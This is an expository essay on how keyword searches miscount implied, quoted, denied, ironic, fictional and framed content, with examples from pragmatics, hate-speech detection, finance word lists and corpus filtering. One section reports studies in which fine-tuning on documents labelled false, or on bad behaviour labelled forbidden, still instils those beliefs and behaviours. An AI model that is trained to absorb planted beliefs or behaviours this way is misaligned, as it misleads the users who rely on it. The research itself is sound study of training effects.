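A paraphrase still states its content. In Blair and Maron's lawsuit documents, the engineers wrote "wire warp" where others wrote "trap correction", and a long enough list of search terms would have found both phrases. But readers also understand a good deal that no sentence states, and there is no term to add to the list for that content.

### Meaning one thing by saying another

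The philosopher H. P. Grice was the first to systematically study how speakers mean more than they say. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers that she has to work. Her answer doesn't mention the party, yet Alan learns from it that she isn't going.

On Grice's theory, Alan could work this out by assuming that Barb is cooperating, which means trying to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as he needs. A remark about work is not relevant to his question by itself, but it becomes relevant if Barb believes that work will keep her from the party. She can expect Alan to see this, and she does nothing to stop him from drawing the conclusion, so she means that she is not going. Grice called this kind of content an implicature.

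The implicature depends on the question as much as on the answer. If Alan had asked what Barb was doing that day, the same words would have meant only that she was going to work. A search for "I have to work" returns both conversations, but neither contains a phrase such as "can't come" that a search could use to find the one where she implies it.

Attitudes can also be implied. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job by writing only that his command of English is excellent and his attendance regular. Both remarks are favourable, but readers will conclude that the student is a poor philosopher. A program that counted positive and negative words would class the letter as praise.

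A simple test separates implicatures from other unstated content. An implicature disappears when the sentence is negated, and the speaker can deny it without contradicting herself. Suppose Barb is asked about a party and says that she has to work, implying that she will miss it. If she said that she does not have to work, nobody would conclude that she will miss the party. She could also say that she has to work but might be able to leave early, which cancels the implicature without contradiction.

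Presuppositions, things a speaker treats as already settled, give the opposite result. "The assistant has stopped lying to its users" presupposes that it used to lie. So do "The assistant has not stopped lying to its users" and the question "Has the assistant stopped lying to its users?" But "The assistant has stopped lying, though it never lied" makes no sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011), a speaker can normally deny a presupposition only when the sentence is negated, questioned or otherwise embedded, as in "It hasn't stopped lying, because it never lied".

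Many presuppositions depend on a particular word, such as "stop", "know" or "again". A search for "stopped" would find the sentence about the assistant, but also unrelated sentences, such as those about buses that stopped. Names, phrases beginning with "the", and spoken emphasis can also trigger presuppositions. Some presuppositions, such as a writer's assumption that the reader understands English, don't depend on any particular word.

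Writers also leave out what everyone takes for granted. Nobody writes "I paid for the book and then I owned it", an example from *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013). Readers already assume that buyers own what they pay for, and they would still assume it if the writer said "I didn't pay for the book" or left the sentence out. A writer can make an exception ("I paid for the book, but the shop kept it"), but readers will then expect an explanation.

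### A broken promise without moral words

Norms often reach readers through all these routes together. Here is a short invented story:

> Dana told her brother she would drive him to the airport on Friday. On Thursday her manager offered her a double shift. She rang her brother at eleven that night and talked about the weather for some time before she mentioned the shift. "I'll get a taxi," he said. She paid for the taxi. At Christmas their mother brought it up again, and nobody at the table took Dana's side.

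Most readers will find at least these norms in it:

- Someone who has said she will do a thing has to do it, even if a better offer comes along.
- Extra pay is not a good enough excuse.
- Someone who is going to let another person down has to tell him beforehand.
- She also has to make good what it costs him.
- Relatives who were not themselves let down may still hold it against her.

A researcher looking for text about the duty to keep promises might search for "promise", "vow", "gave her word", "duty", "obligation", "ought", "should", "must", "wrong", "fault", "blame", "guilty", "sorry", "apologise" and "forgive". None of these occurs in the story. Someone who had already read it could search for "paid for the taxi", but the results would mostly be about travel, and the search would miss stories about broken promises that don't mention a taxi.

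The cancellation test shows that the story's main norm behaves partly like an implicature. Suppose the story ended with the remark that this family blamed Dana for everything, whether or not she was at fault. Their silence at Christmas would then be poor evidence that she had done anything wrong, and the norm would lose much of its support. The word "again" presupposes that their mother had complained before. The story also makes sense only to a reader who already assumes that telling someone "I'll drive you" creates a commitment.

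If Dana had turned down the shift, there would be hardly any story. "Dana had told her brother that she would drive him to the airport, and on Friday she did" gives a reader little reason to think about promises. Most people probably keep most promises of this size, and people rarely write about doing so.

### Why a low count fits both a rare norm and a universal one

Gordon and Van Durme use the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They looked up everyday events in word and phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. "Was late" was fifteen times as common as "was on time". The text mentioned people's eyes 18 million times and their spleens 47,000 times.

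According to official figures, the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. It contained about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash and fewer than three for each motorcycle crash. These ratios are rough because the text also covers other countries and years, but no plausible correction would bring them close together.

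Gordon and Van Durme explain this partly by Grice's principle that speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more. The more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence. People also write more about what they find interesting or valuable, and this bias varies by genre.

A toy model shows what this could do to a count of norms. Let a be the share of writers who accept a norm, and suppose that they state it only when somebody might disagree, so that the chance of stating it is proportional to 1 − a. The number of statements is then proportional to

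a(1 − a).

This is 0.0475 when either 5 percent or 95 percent of writers accept the norm, and it is highest when half do. Under these assumptions, a researcher who found few statements of a norm could not tell whether almost nobody or almost everybody accepted it, and a rising count could mean either that the norm was spreading or that people had begun to doubt it.

Real norms do not follow the curve so neatly. Nearly everyone accepts that murder is wrong, and people still say so constantly, in laws, sermons and courtrooms. This fits Gordon and Van Durme's observation that people mention what they value even when it is unsurprising. So a universal norm need not have a low count. But when a researcher does find a low count, it could mean either that few people hold the norm or that nearly everyone takes it for granted.

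A bigger corpus doesn't help, because the people who write it leave out the same kinds of things. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied the captions that developers use to train models on images. A person who posts a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say how many people are standing behind the field. In LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captions, 8.8 percent contained a word associated with counting. From reading 100 sampled matches, they estimated that only 1.7 percent of captions gave a count of something visible in the picture. For words about spatial position, the share fell from 0.3 to 0.1 percent.

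They also compared captions of the same photographs written under different instructions. Some instructions produced two to three times as many mentions of number and position as others. Because the photographs were the same, the difference came entirely from what the writers thought they should mention.

Sentences that report an exception can reveal some of what people leave unsaid. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break, and Gordon and Van Durme recommend looking for such patterns. "She never turned up, and oddly nobody minded" would similarly imply a norm about keeping appointments. Such sentences are good evidence that an expectation exists but poor evidence of how common it is, since they appear only when something unexpected has happened and someone has found it worth writing down.

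A language model may have learned the assumption even if the count is low. Shwartz and Choi found in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* that models judge the plausibility of common but unspoken things better than the text alone would suggest, although they also overestimate very rare ones.

### Hostility without hostile words

Hate speech researchers have practical reasons to measure how much a word list misses, because people who want to avoid moderators learn which words to leave out. For *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) collected 4.7 million tweets from prominent accounts of American hate groups. They kept tweets about each group's favourite subjects, then used a classifier and two published lists of offensive terms to remove the openly abusive ones. Three crowd workers read each of about 19,000 remaining tweets. By majority vote, they labelled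 4,909 implicitly hateful, 933 explicitly hateful, and the rest not hateful.

ElSherief and colleagues removed every tweet that contained a word from either of the two lists, and about three in ten of the remaining tweets were hateful. A search with the same lists would have had a recall of zero on those hateful tweets. In one of them, the writer remarks that it is no coincidence that the best places to live are majority white, using only words that could appear in a housing survey. Because the researchers deliberately removed most of the explicit hate, the ratio of implicit to explicit hate in their data can't be generalized to hate speech as a whole.

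Earlier datasets that ElSherief and colleagues compared give better evidence about natural frequencies. In a random sample of posts from Gab, a social network, 28.2 percent of the hateful posts contained a swear word, compared with 7.8 percent of those on Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The figures were about 70 and 74 percent in two datasets that other researchers had gathered by searching for offensive terms, mostly because of how they had searched. A fuller list that included slurs would catch more hateful posts. Still, if someone used swear words to compare hatred on Gab and Stormfront, the difference in recall alone would inflate Gab's count 3.6 times relative to Stormfront's.

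Classifiers that learn from labelled examples did better than word lists, but by less than one might hope. The best model in the 2021 study had an F-score (which combines precision and recall) of 70 out of 100, compared with 64 for a classifier that used only words and short phrases. In a sample of 100 hateful tweets that the best model missed, 19 depended on a relation between clauses, such as an "and" that readers took to mean "because".

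More recent papers disagree about how hard implicit hate and abuse still are to detect. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) says implicit hate is far harder to detect than explicit hate, but the studies it cites for this are from 2021 and 2023. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (2025) cites a study from the same year in which GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 identified implicitly abusive language nearly as well as humans.

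### How well models recover what is implied

If a language model can read for implied content, a researcher no longer needs a string to search for. In *ImpliRet*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tested searching and reading separately. They generated short chats and forum posts that each implied one fact, and wrote a plain question about each fact. A post might mention that Lenna was at Big Ben, and the question would be "Who was in the UK?" Each search had to find the one right document among 1,500.

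Each search scored from 0 to 100, depending on how near the top of the first ten results the right document came. A standard keyword method averaged 12.2. The best of the other methods, which compared embeddings of the question and the documents, averaged 14.9. But when three language models were given only the right document and the question, their answers contained between 82 and 93 percent of the words in the correct answer. The models could usually recover the fact by reading the document, though the search methods rarely ranked that document near the top. When the models were given thirty similar documents at once, the best of them fell to 56 percent, so a model used to count an implied idea would have to read the documents one at a time.

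Inferring those facts took only arithmetic, dates or a little geography. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested whether language models can identify what speakers mean, using 1,886 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 97 percent on English items written for the test. On harder items from the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, it scored 87 percent where a speaker broke one of Grice's rules to imply something, compared with 79 percent for ten native speakers. It also beat them on humour and irony. Most of the other seven models did worse than people, and Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, got fewer than half of these items right. The models' wrong answers were usually the literal reading.

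*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) documents the opposite mistake. Arai and Ren kept a question fixed and changed the situation around it. "Have you done your homework?" means "stop playing" when a stern father asks a daughter who is gaming, and "I haven't done mine" when a panicked student asks classmates. On 400 hard items, individual people chose the reading that people generally agreed on 88 percent of the time on average, and the best of twelve models chose it 67 percent of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because Arai and Ren chose the hard items partly for low agreement between models and people. Newer models may also do better.

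The direction of the errors matters more for counting than the score. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one struggling with heavy groceries whether they need help. People took this as a kind offer, but a model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." Arai and Ren repeatedly found this tendency to read in hostility. A model with that tendency would overstate how much contempt a corpus contains, and one that reads literally would understate it. The same count could contain both kinds of error, which would cancel out only by luck.

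### Whether implied content is definite enough to count

Some philosophers doubt that there is always a fact about what a speaker has implied, for reasons set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on implicature. Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" usually implies that not all do. The standard explanation is that the speaker would have said "all" if it were true. But by the same reasoning "some" would imply "not several", and nobody takes it that way. Metaphors are even harder to interpret. A commentator who called Iraq "Bush's Vietnam" may have meant that America lost the war, that it had bad reasons for starting it, or something else. If even the speaker's contemporaries can't settle this, a count of what millions of passages imply might seem to have no right answer.

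This is a serious objection to Grice's theory, which was meant to predict implicatures from general principles. It is less damaging to counting, which requires only that readers reach the same conclusion, and they often do. At least four out of five readers chose the same interpretation for 80.8 percent of Arai and Ren's items. Had they picked at random from the five options, this would have happened for about 3 percent.

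Agreement is lower for hate speech and depends on how fine the distinctions are. In the study by ElSherief and colleagues, the three crowd workers chose between explicit, implicit and no hate, and were unanimous on only 45.6 percent of the tweets. When crowd workers sorted implicit hate into finer categories, such as grievance or intimidation, they agreed less than 30 percent of the time. Three trained research assistants did better, with a kappa of 0.61 on one batch and 0.55 on a later one. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

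Stories give similar results. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) collected 709 fables with morals that readers have to infer. In one, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat, and the wolf tells her that getting her head back is reward enough. The moral is to expect no reward for serving the wicked. In a trial round, annotators choosing between five candidate morals agreed with kappas of 0.6 to 0.75. Models were less consistent, and even the best contradicted their own answers in about a fifth of cases when the question took a different form. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) found that people who labelled the values in story morals agreed most when the moral named the value outright, and less when it was abstract.

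Marcuzzo and colleagues also found that the task becomes much more open-ended when the moral has to be written from scratch. A coder who is counting one norm doesn't have to do this. Two readers of the story about Dana may list different norms and still agree that it treats her as bound by what she told her brother. The count depends only on whether the story treats her as bound, and a written rule can make that judgment fairly precise. Where trained readers still disagree, the result should be reported as a range that depends on how strictly they apply the rule.

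Coders can also agree because they share a blind spot. If they all take a norm for granted, they may all fail to notice that a passage conveys it, and their agreement would then be high and their count too low. Asking about the norm by name should help, since people recognise assumptions more easily than they list them. But the answer still depends on the reader. Marcuzzo and colleagues replaced some of the fables' original morals because they reflected outdated values, although the fabulists presumably expected their readers to accept those morals.

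## When the words are present but the idea or attitude is not

Paraphrase and implication lower a search's recall. Its precision falls when documents contain the exact string but do not express what someone is trying to count. The string "AI will kill us all" fits easily into six invented sentences:

| Form | Sentence | Who claims what |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "I have studied this for years, and AI will kill us all." | The writer claims it. |
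| Denial | "It is not true that AI will kill us all." | The writer claims the opposite. |
| Quotation under criticism | "The senator's line that 'AI will kill us all' is scaremongering." | According to the writer, who disapproves, the senator claims it. |
| Irony | "My phone changed 'meeting' to 'meatball' again. Clearly, AI will kill us all." | Nobody claims it. The writer suggests that AI is too clumsy to be a threat. |
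| Villain's line in a novel | "'AI will kill us all,' said Voss, and he locked the laboratory." | Voss claims it inside the story. The novelist does not. |
| Report of a fear | "My mother is afraid that AI will kill us all." | The writer claims only that the mother is afraid. She may think it unlikely and fear it anyway. |

A search returns all six. All of them are correct hits if the researcher is counting texts that present the idea, whether or not anyone endorses it, but only one is correct if the researcher is counting writers who believe it.

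Adding conditions to the query doesn't solve this problem. Excluding hits that contain "not" would remove the denial, but it would also remove the assertion "I do not doubt that AI will kill us all" and keep "Only a fool thinks that AI will kill us all", which rejects the idea.

### Use, mention and the speakers in a story

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who says that robots are dangerous uses the word "robots", while someone who says that "robots" has six letters mentions it. Quoting is a kind of mentioning, so the senator's critic mentions the senator's words.

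The distinction between using and mentioning words does not show whether a writer believes them. The people who wrote the denial and the report of a fear both use the words, but inside a larger sentence that doesn't assert them. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, point out that neither using nor mentioning a statement necessarily commits the speaker to its truth.

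Irony is harder to classify. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued in 1981 that an ironic speaker mentions a thought in order to mock it, echoing people who might hold it. On this account, the owner of the phone is echoing people who worry about AI. Irony needs no quotation marks and often has no other outward sign.

Cao and colleagues found that some language models now recognise irony well, but counting ironic remarks in a corpus is harder, because most hits are probably sincere. Suppose 10 of 1,000 hits are ironic, and a model finds all 10 but also misreads 3 percent of the sincere ones. It will then label about 40 hits as ironic, about 30 of them wrongly.

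The words in a novel may belong to a character or an invented narrator, so they don't necessarily express the author's views. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026), an essay on why AI developers value novels, quotes the phrase "varieties of human failure" from Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me* and credits it to Adam, an artificial man in the novel, not to McEwan. A search for the phrase would find both the novel and the essay, but neither result would show what McEwan thinks.

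The character who says a line may not believe it either. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), which describes how to train a model to write fiction, notes that the model has to produce unreliable narrators and characters who lie or manipulate. Voss might be lying to frighten his staff. A reader might need the rest of the book to find out, but the search matches only five words.

### Words in another sense

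The simplest precision error occurs when a word has a different meaning in the texts being searched. Finance researchers often measured the tone of company reports by counting negative words from the Harvard dictionary, a list made for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, tested this list on 50,115 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. They found that 73.8 percent of the occurrences counted as negative were of words that are not normally negative in finance, such as "tax", "cost", "capital" and "liability". The list also included "vice", which often appears in these reports as part of the title "vice president".

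Loughran and McDonald judged each word on the list, not each occurrence in the reports. An occurrence of "cost" that did report bad news therefore counts as an error, so the remaining 26 percent is only a rough estimate of the list's precision.

Some of the errors were systematic. The list includes "mine", "cancer" and "crude", so a mining firm or an oil producer could score as negative even in a good year. Comparing industries with this list would partly measure what they sell.

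Loughran and McDonald then made their own list of 2,337 words that are usually negative in finance. Companies whose reports contained more of these words tended to have lower returns in the days after filing, a pattern that the Harvard list did not show. But the two lists gave similar results once they reduced the influence of common words. They did this partly by multiplying each word's score by

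log(N / d),

where N is the number of reports and d is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every report gets a weight of log 1, which is zero, so words like "board" and "tax" hardly matter. The weighting brought out a link between the Harvard list and returns in those same few days, but it would not help someone who wanted to know how many negative statements the reports contain, because a weighted score is no longer a count.

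Negation distorts counts of positive words more than counts of negative ones, because companies often put bad news in positive words, as in "did not benefit", but rarely put good news in negative words, as in "not downgraded". Loughran and McDonald (2015) concluded in *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis* that Diction, another widely used tool, probably misclassifies about 83 percent of the words it treats as optimistic in annual reports and 70 percent of those it treats as pessimistic. The words "not" and "no" made up more than 45 percent of its pessimistic count, so reporting "no defaults" would have made a company seem more pessimistic.

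### Tone and stance

Even a list with no errors of this kind would not show what a writer is for or against. Sentiment is the general tone of a text, while an attitude, or stance, always has a target. Researchers have often used sentiment to measure stance. *Stay Tuned*, a study of stance detection with large language models, describes adding up the sentiment scores of individual words as one of three common ways to estimate stance. It cites Bestvater and Monroe (2023) among those who found that models detect stance better after training on labelled examples.

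Tweets about Brett Kavanaugh show how far tone and stance can diverge. In 2018, while the US Senate was considering his nomination to the Supreme Court, a professor accused him of sexual assault. His supporters were angry about the accusation and the delay, and his opponents were angry about the nomination, so both sides wrote mostly in negative terms. Anyone who treated tone as opinion would have concluded that liberals and conservatives disliked Kavanaugh about equally. In a hand-labelled sample, sentiment and stance had a correlation of 0.03. A language model trained to recognise sentiment had an F-score of 95 out of 100 on that task, but its predictions of stance were little better than chance. The same model scored 94 when trained to recognise stance.

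The error is sometimes smaller. In survey answers that mentioned Donald Trump, sentiment and stance had a correlation of 0.51, and classifiers trained on one lost about 9 points on average when predicting the other. In tweets about the 2017 Women's March, people who wrote negatively were more likely to support the march than to oppose it, since they were often angry at the incoming administration. Negative tone is therefore a more precise sign of opposition for some subjects than for others, and a comparison between subjects would partly reflect that difference.

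In text about AI, an engineer who is furious that a regulator blocked a new model and a campaigner who is furious that a company built it may use many of the same words.

### Repeating a claim to refute it

People who argue against a claim usually repeat some of it. Gligorić and colleagues studied 1,826 pairs of texts, each made up of a hateful or false statement and a reply opposing it. The longest run of words that a reply shared with the statement averaged 3.4 words. One reply rejects the claim that a Covid vaccine is "an experimental gene therapy". A search for that phrase would return both the false claim and the correction.

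Language models can mistake replies to hate speech and misinformation for the harmful language itself. In one test, GPT-4 made the fewest errors overall, but it still misclassified 20 percent of the replies to hate speech and 23 percent of the replies to misinformation. It did better when asked directly whether a text was hateful or misleading, wrongly flagging 9 percent of the replies to hate speech and 10 percent of the replies to misinformation. A smaller classifier built to detect fake news flagged 98 percent of the replies to misinformation, so it was probably recognising little more than the topic.

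GPT-4 made more errors on replies that contained quotation marks, even though these might signal that the writer is only mentioning a claim. It wrongly flagged 25 percent of the replies to misinformation that contained them, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language. Error rates also varied by subject. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12 percent of the replies to hatred of Jews as hateful, but only 1 percent of the replies to hatred of women.

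Better instructions removed most of these errors. When the prompt defined use and mention, gave examples and asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, the share of wrongly flagged replies fell from 8.9 to 1.6 percent for hate speech and from 10.2 to 4.2 percent for misinformation. The share of harmful statements it caught fell by less than three percentage points. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may require less detailed instructions.

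Rebuttals can also make string counts move in the opposite direction from endorsements. Suppose that 1,000 posts repeat a false claim about a vaccine in one year, and 900 of their writers believe it. The next year, believers write 500 posts, but doctors and journalists write 1,500 that quote the claim and correct it. Hits double to 2,000, while endorsements fall from 900 to 500.

### What a word filter removed

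Developers have made precision errors on a far larger scale by using offensive words to find offensive pages. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a corpus drawn from one month of Common Crawl's web pages. C4's developers had removed every page that contained any word on a list of obscene terms, originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's automatic suggestions.

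Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the word filter. The filter reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, removing 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, and the remaining pages about 430. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so a rule like this tends to remove long texts whatever they are about.

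To find out what was missing, they used a computer to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Some of the others were about science, medicine, law and politics. The 31 percent figure probably understates the filter's precision, because the developers also wanted to remove hateful and otherwise offensive text.

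The errors were more common in some dialects and topics than in others. The filter removed 42 percent of the documents that a dialect classifier labeled African American English, but only 6 percent of those it labeled white-aligned English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of the removed pages that contained the word "gay" and judged 36 percent of them to be inoffensive or non-sexual.

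Such a filter also affects later string counts in the corpus. The word "sex" is on the list, so a search for it in C4 should find nothing, although some remaining pages surely discuss sex in other words. Blocklists of whole websites have a similar problem. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that commonly used blocklists include popular blogging platforms and pop culture sites.

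A more recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), applied two word-list filters and two classifier filters to sentences from Common Crawl. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those that a filter had flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure is not an estimate of the filters' precision across the web. The students were also judging whether to remove each sentence rather than whether it was offensive, and their agreement was only moderate (kappa = 0.46).

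The audit's comparison between groups does not depend on the students. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual terms used for C4 matched 77 percent of those that mentioned transgender people and 49 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs matched slightly fewer of the sentences that mentioned transgender people (3.5 percent against 5.7 percent), which Stranisci and colleagues attribute to its lack of slurs against them. Two lists meant to remove harmful text can therefore give opposite impressions of which group such text is about.

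### Whether a denied, ironic or fictional mention counts

A historian who wants to know how many people believed that machines would destroy humanity shouldn't count the denial, the joke or Voss's line as endorsements. The historian might still count all three when asking how familiar the idea was, because people seldom deny an idea that nobody has suggested, and an ironic remark works only if readers recognise the view it mocks.

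To predict how a language model will behave, we have to ask what it learns from each kind of mention. A person who reads that a story is false usually remembers both the story and that it is false. A model in training may not, and several researchers have tested this by fine-tuning models (training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts).

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) generated tens of thousands of documents that treated a false claim as true, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. After training on them, Llama 3.3 70B often used the claim in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. The researchers then labelled every document at the top as synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, they also identified the false parts. These warnings weakened the model's belief in blatant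 falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible claims. When asked, the models easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy.

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, ran a similar test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using documents created by Mayne and colleagues. One set describes the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. In the labelled version, statements before and after each document explain that none of it happened. Penman also built a small network, Goggles, that changes the training signal so that the model learns the content as fiction even from unlabelled documents. The table gives the share of answers that identified the claims as fictional after each kind of training. The last two columns come from much shorter training runs.

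| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents labelled as fictional | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Documents without labels, trained through Goggles | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |

The labels did not measurably help. On average, the model called the claims fictional 9 percent of the time after training on labelled documents and 15 percent after training on unlabelled ones. With Goggles, the model usually called the claims fictional even though its training documents presented them as fact. Even a careful count of the documents could not have predicted this, because the difference came from the training method.

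The effect extends beyond facts to behaviour. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues also trained a model on examples of bad behaviour that were labelled as forbidden. The model took up the behaviour at nearly the same rate as one trained on the examples without the label.

Language models can also misread plain negation. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested models on negated statements about which country a city is in. Before post-training, two of the models answered "False" to almost all of them. The study also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on statements without negation. On negated statements, the probe reversed true and false because it tracked whether the city and country belonged together and ignored the "not". Post-training corrected the models' answers. The experiment measured how models read denials, not what they learn from being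 trained on them, so it is at most a hint that denials in pretraining text could strengthen the association they deny.

#### Pretending and playing a role

One kind of framing did keep a model from believing the false facts in its training data. Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with chats, and began each chat with a list of the false facts, labelled as false, and an instruction to pretend they were true. After this training, the model did not believe the facts when this opening was removed. Slocum and colleagues think the training probably changed how the model plays a role, but not its ordinary answers. A similar opening in documents weakened belief but did not always prevent it.

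Playing a role does not by itself stop a model from adopting a belief, however. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models that were told they were ordinary people talking to a counsellor, and were trained on reactions that fitted a certain belief. When tested without the role, the models still chose the belief more often than chance in all 30 combinations of model and test setting, and the shift kept between 44 and 88 percent of its original size. This result may be compatible with the earlier one, since the chats named specific facts and called them false, while the counsellor setting gave the model a role without calling anything in it untrue.

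A novel is closer to the counsellor setting. It rarely includes a statement that the villain is wrong, and it can affect a model in ways that don't involve belief. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compared two small models trained on equal amounts of text, one on Wikipedia alone and the other on a mix that included fiction. The model trained on the mix was worse at predicting Wikipedia text overall but better at predicting words such as "you" and "could". *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that stories can also pass on a character's habits to an assistant.

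None of these experiments shows how much a mention affects a model during pretraining. Most of them trained a finished model on thousands of documents that agreed with one another, whereas a web corpus includes writing by people who disagree. In the studies of false claims, the warnings appeared mainly at the beginning and end of documents in which every paragraph was written as if the claim were true. An article that argues against a claim throughout might have a different effect. Penman also cites Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), who found that models learn to give more weight to sources that appear reliable. Still, the results are strong enough to rule out the assumption that a denied or fictional claim has no effect on a model.

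#### Different totals from the same hits

Which mentions should count depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Suppose a search for "AI will kill us all" returns 1,000 documents, of which 300 assert it, 300 deny it and 400 have a fictional character say it. A historian studying belief would count only the 300 assertions, while one studying how widely people knew the idea would count all 1,000 documents.

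For predicting a model's behaviour, the weights would have to come from experiments. If a denial turned out to have 0.9 times the effect of an assertion, and a line of fiction half the effect, the total would be

300 + 0.9 × 300 + 0.5 × 400 = 770.

Another training method, such as Penman's, could give the same documents quite different weights. All these totals start from the same 1,000 hits, and the choice between them depends on what the researcher wants to explain, which can't be determined from the search string.

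## Frames and narratives spread over many sentences or documents

People can point to a villain's line in a novel even if they disagree about whether to count it, but some content isn't in any one line. It comes from which facts a report puts first and which it leaves out, from how the events of a story lead to one another, or from what thousands of texts have in common.

### Two frames in the same words

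Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient, so as to promote a certain view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. His example is the cold war frame, which dominated American news about foreign affairs until shortly before he wrote. News reports singled out certain civil wars as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheist aggressors and favoured American support for the other side. One sentence can perform several of these four functions, though many sentences perform none.

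Here are two invented reports of the same event:

> A triage program ranked Daniel Hale, 71, as low risk on Tuesday night, and he was dead by midnight. A nurse had disagreed with the ranking, but only a doctor can change it. One doctor was on duty, covering three wards.

> One doctor was on duty on Tuesday night, covering three wards, and by midnight Daniel Hale, 71, was dead. A triage program had ranked him as low risk. A nurse had disagreed, but only a doctor can change the program's ranking.

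The two reports give the same facts in the same words, except that one has "he" where the other has "him". Neither names a cause or proposes a remedy. But the first puts the death straight after the ranking, so many readers will see a machine's bad judgment as the problem and conclude that nurses should be able to overrule it. The second puts the death straight after the shortage of doctors, which makes hiring more doctors seem the natural remedy and the program seem a minor detail.

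Someone counting reports in which AI harms people might well include the first report and leave out the second. A search for single words, even many joined with AND or OR, could not separate them unless it included one of the two pronouns. The phrase "program ranked Daniel" would separate them but would be useless for finding other reports with the same frame.

Frames also depend on what a text leaves out, which Entman thinks may matter as much as what it includes. While Americans debated how to respond to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, their news reports offered two remedies: war now, or sanctions now and probably war later. They left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A search can list all the articles about Iraq that lack the word "negotiation", but some of them lack it because they are about oil prices. To notice the omission, a reader has to know what else the article could have proposed.

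Some frames have a standard name. Entman cites William Gamson's observation that a term such as "affirmative action" can encode a frame, and that once most people accept the term, anyone who uses a different one may lose credibility or confuse the audience. String counts should work much better for such frames.

### Agreeing on the frame but not on the words

In *The Media Frames Corpus* (2015), Card, Boydstun and colleagues tested how consistently readers can identify frames. Nineteen undergraduates labelled thousands of articles about immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage, drawn from more than two decades of news in 13 American papers. They used 15 categories meant to suit any policy issue, including economics, morality, crime, public opinion and one for anything else. The students marked every category they found in an article, highlighted the passages that suggested each one, and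 chose one primary frame for the whole article.

In *Generalizability of Media Frames* (Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues, 2025), student annotators agreed far more about which frame an article had than about which words expressed it. Agreement on the primary frame improved with training but never exceeded 0.70 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Average agreement on the highlighted passages ranged from 0.08 for same-sex marriage to 0.23 for smoking.

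Card and colleagues consider the agreement measure for passages too harsh. It squares the length of any text that only one person highlighted, so a difference of 50 characters counts as 2,500. The students also had little guidance on where a passage should begin or end. Still, one would expect low agreement on passages if a frame comes from an article as a whole.

Some of the disagreement about frames came from different readings of the text rather than mistakes. Two students who labelled the same editorial on immigration agreed about every economic passage, but one thought the opening paragraph was about policy and the other thought it was about public opinion. Card and colleagues treat such differences as information about how different audiences read a text. A count of frames should therefore include how many readers see the frame in each article, because a yes or no would hide their disagreement.

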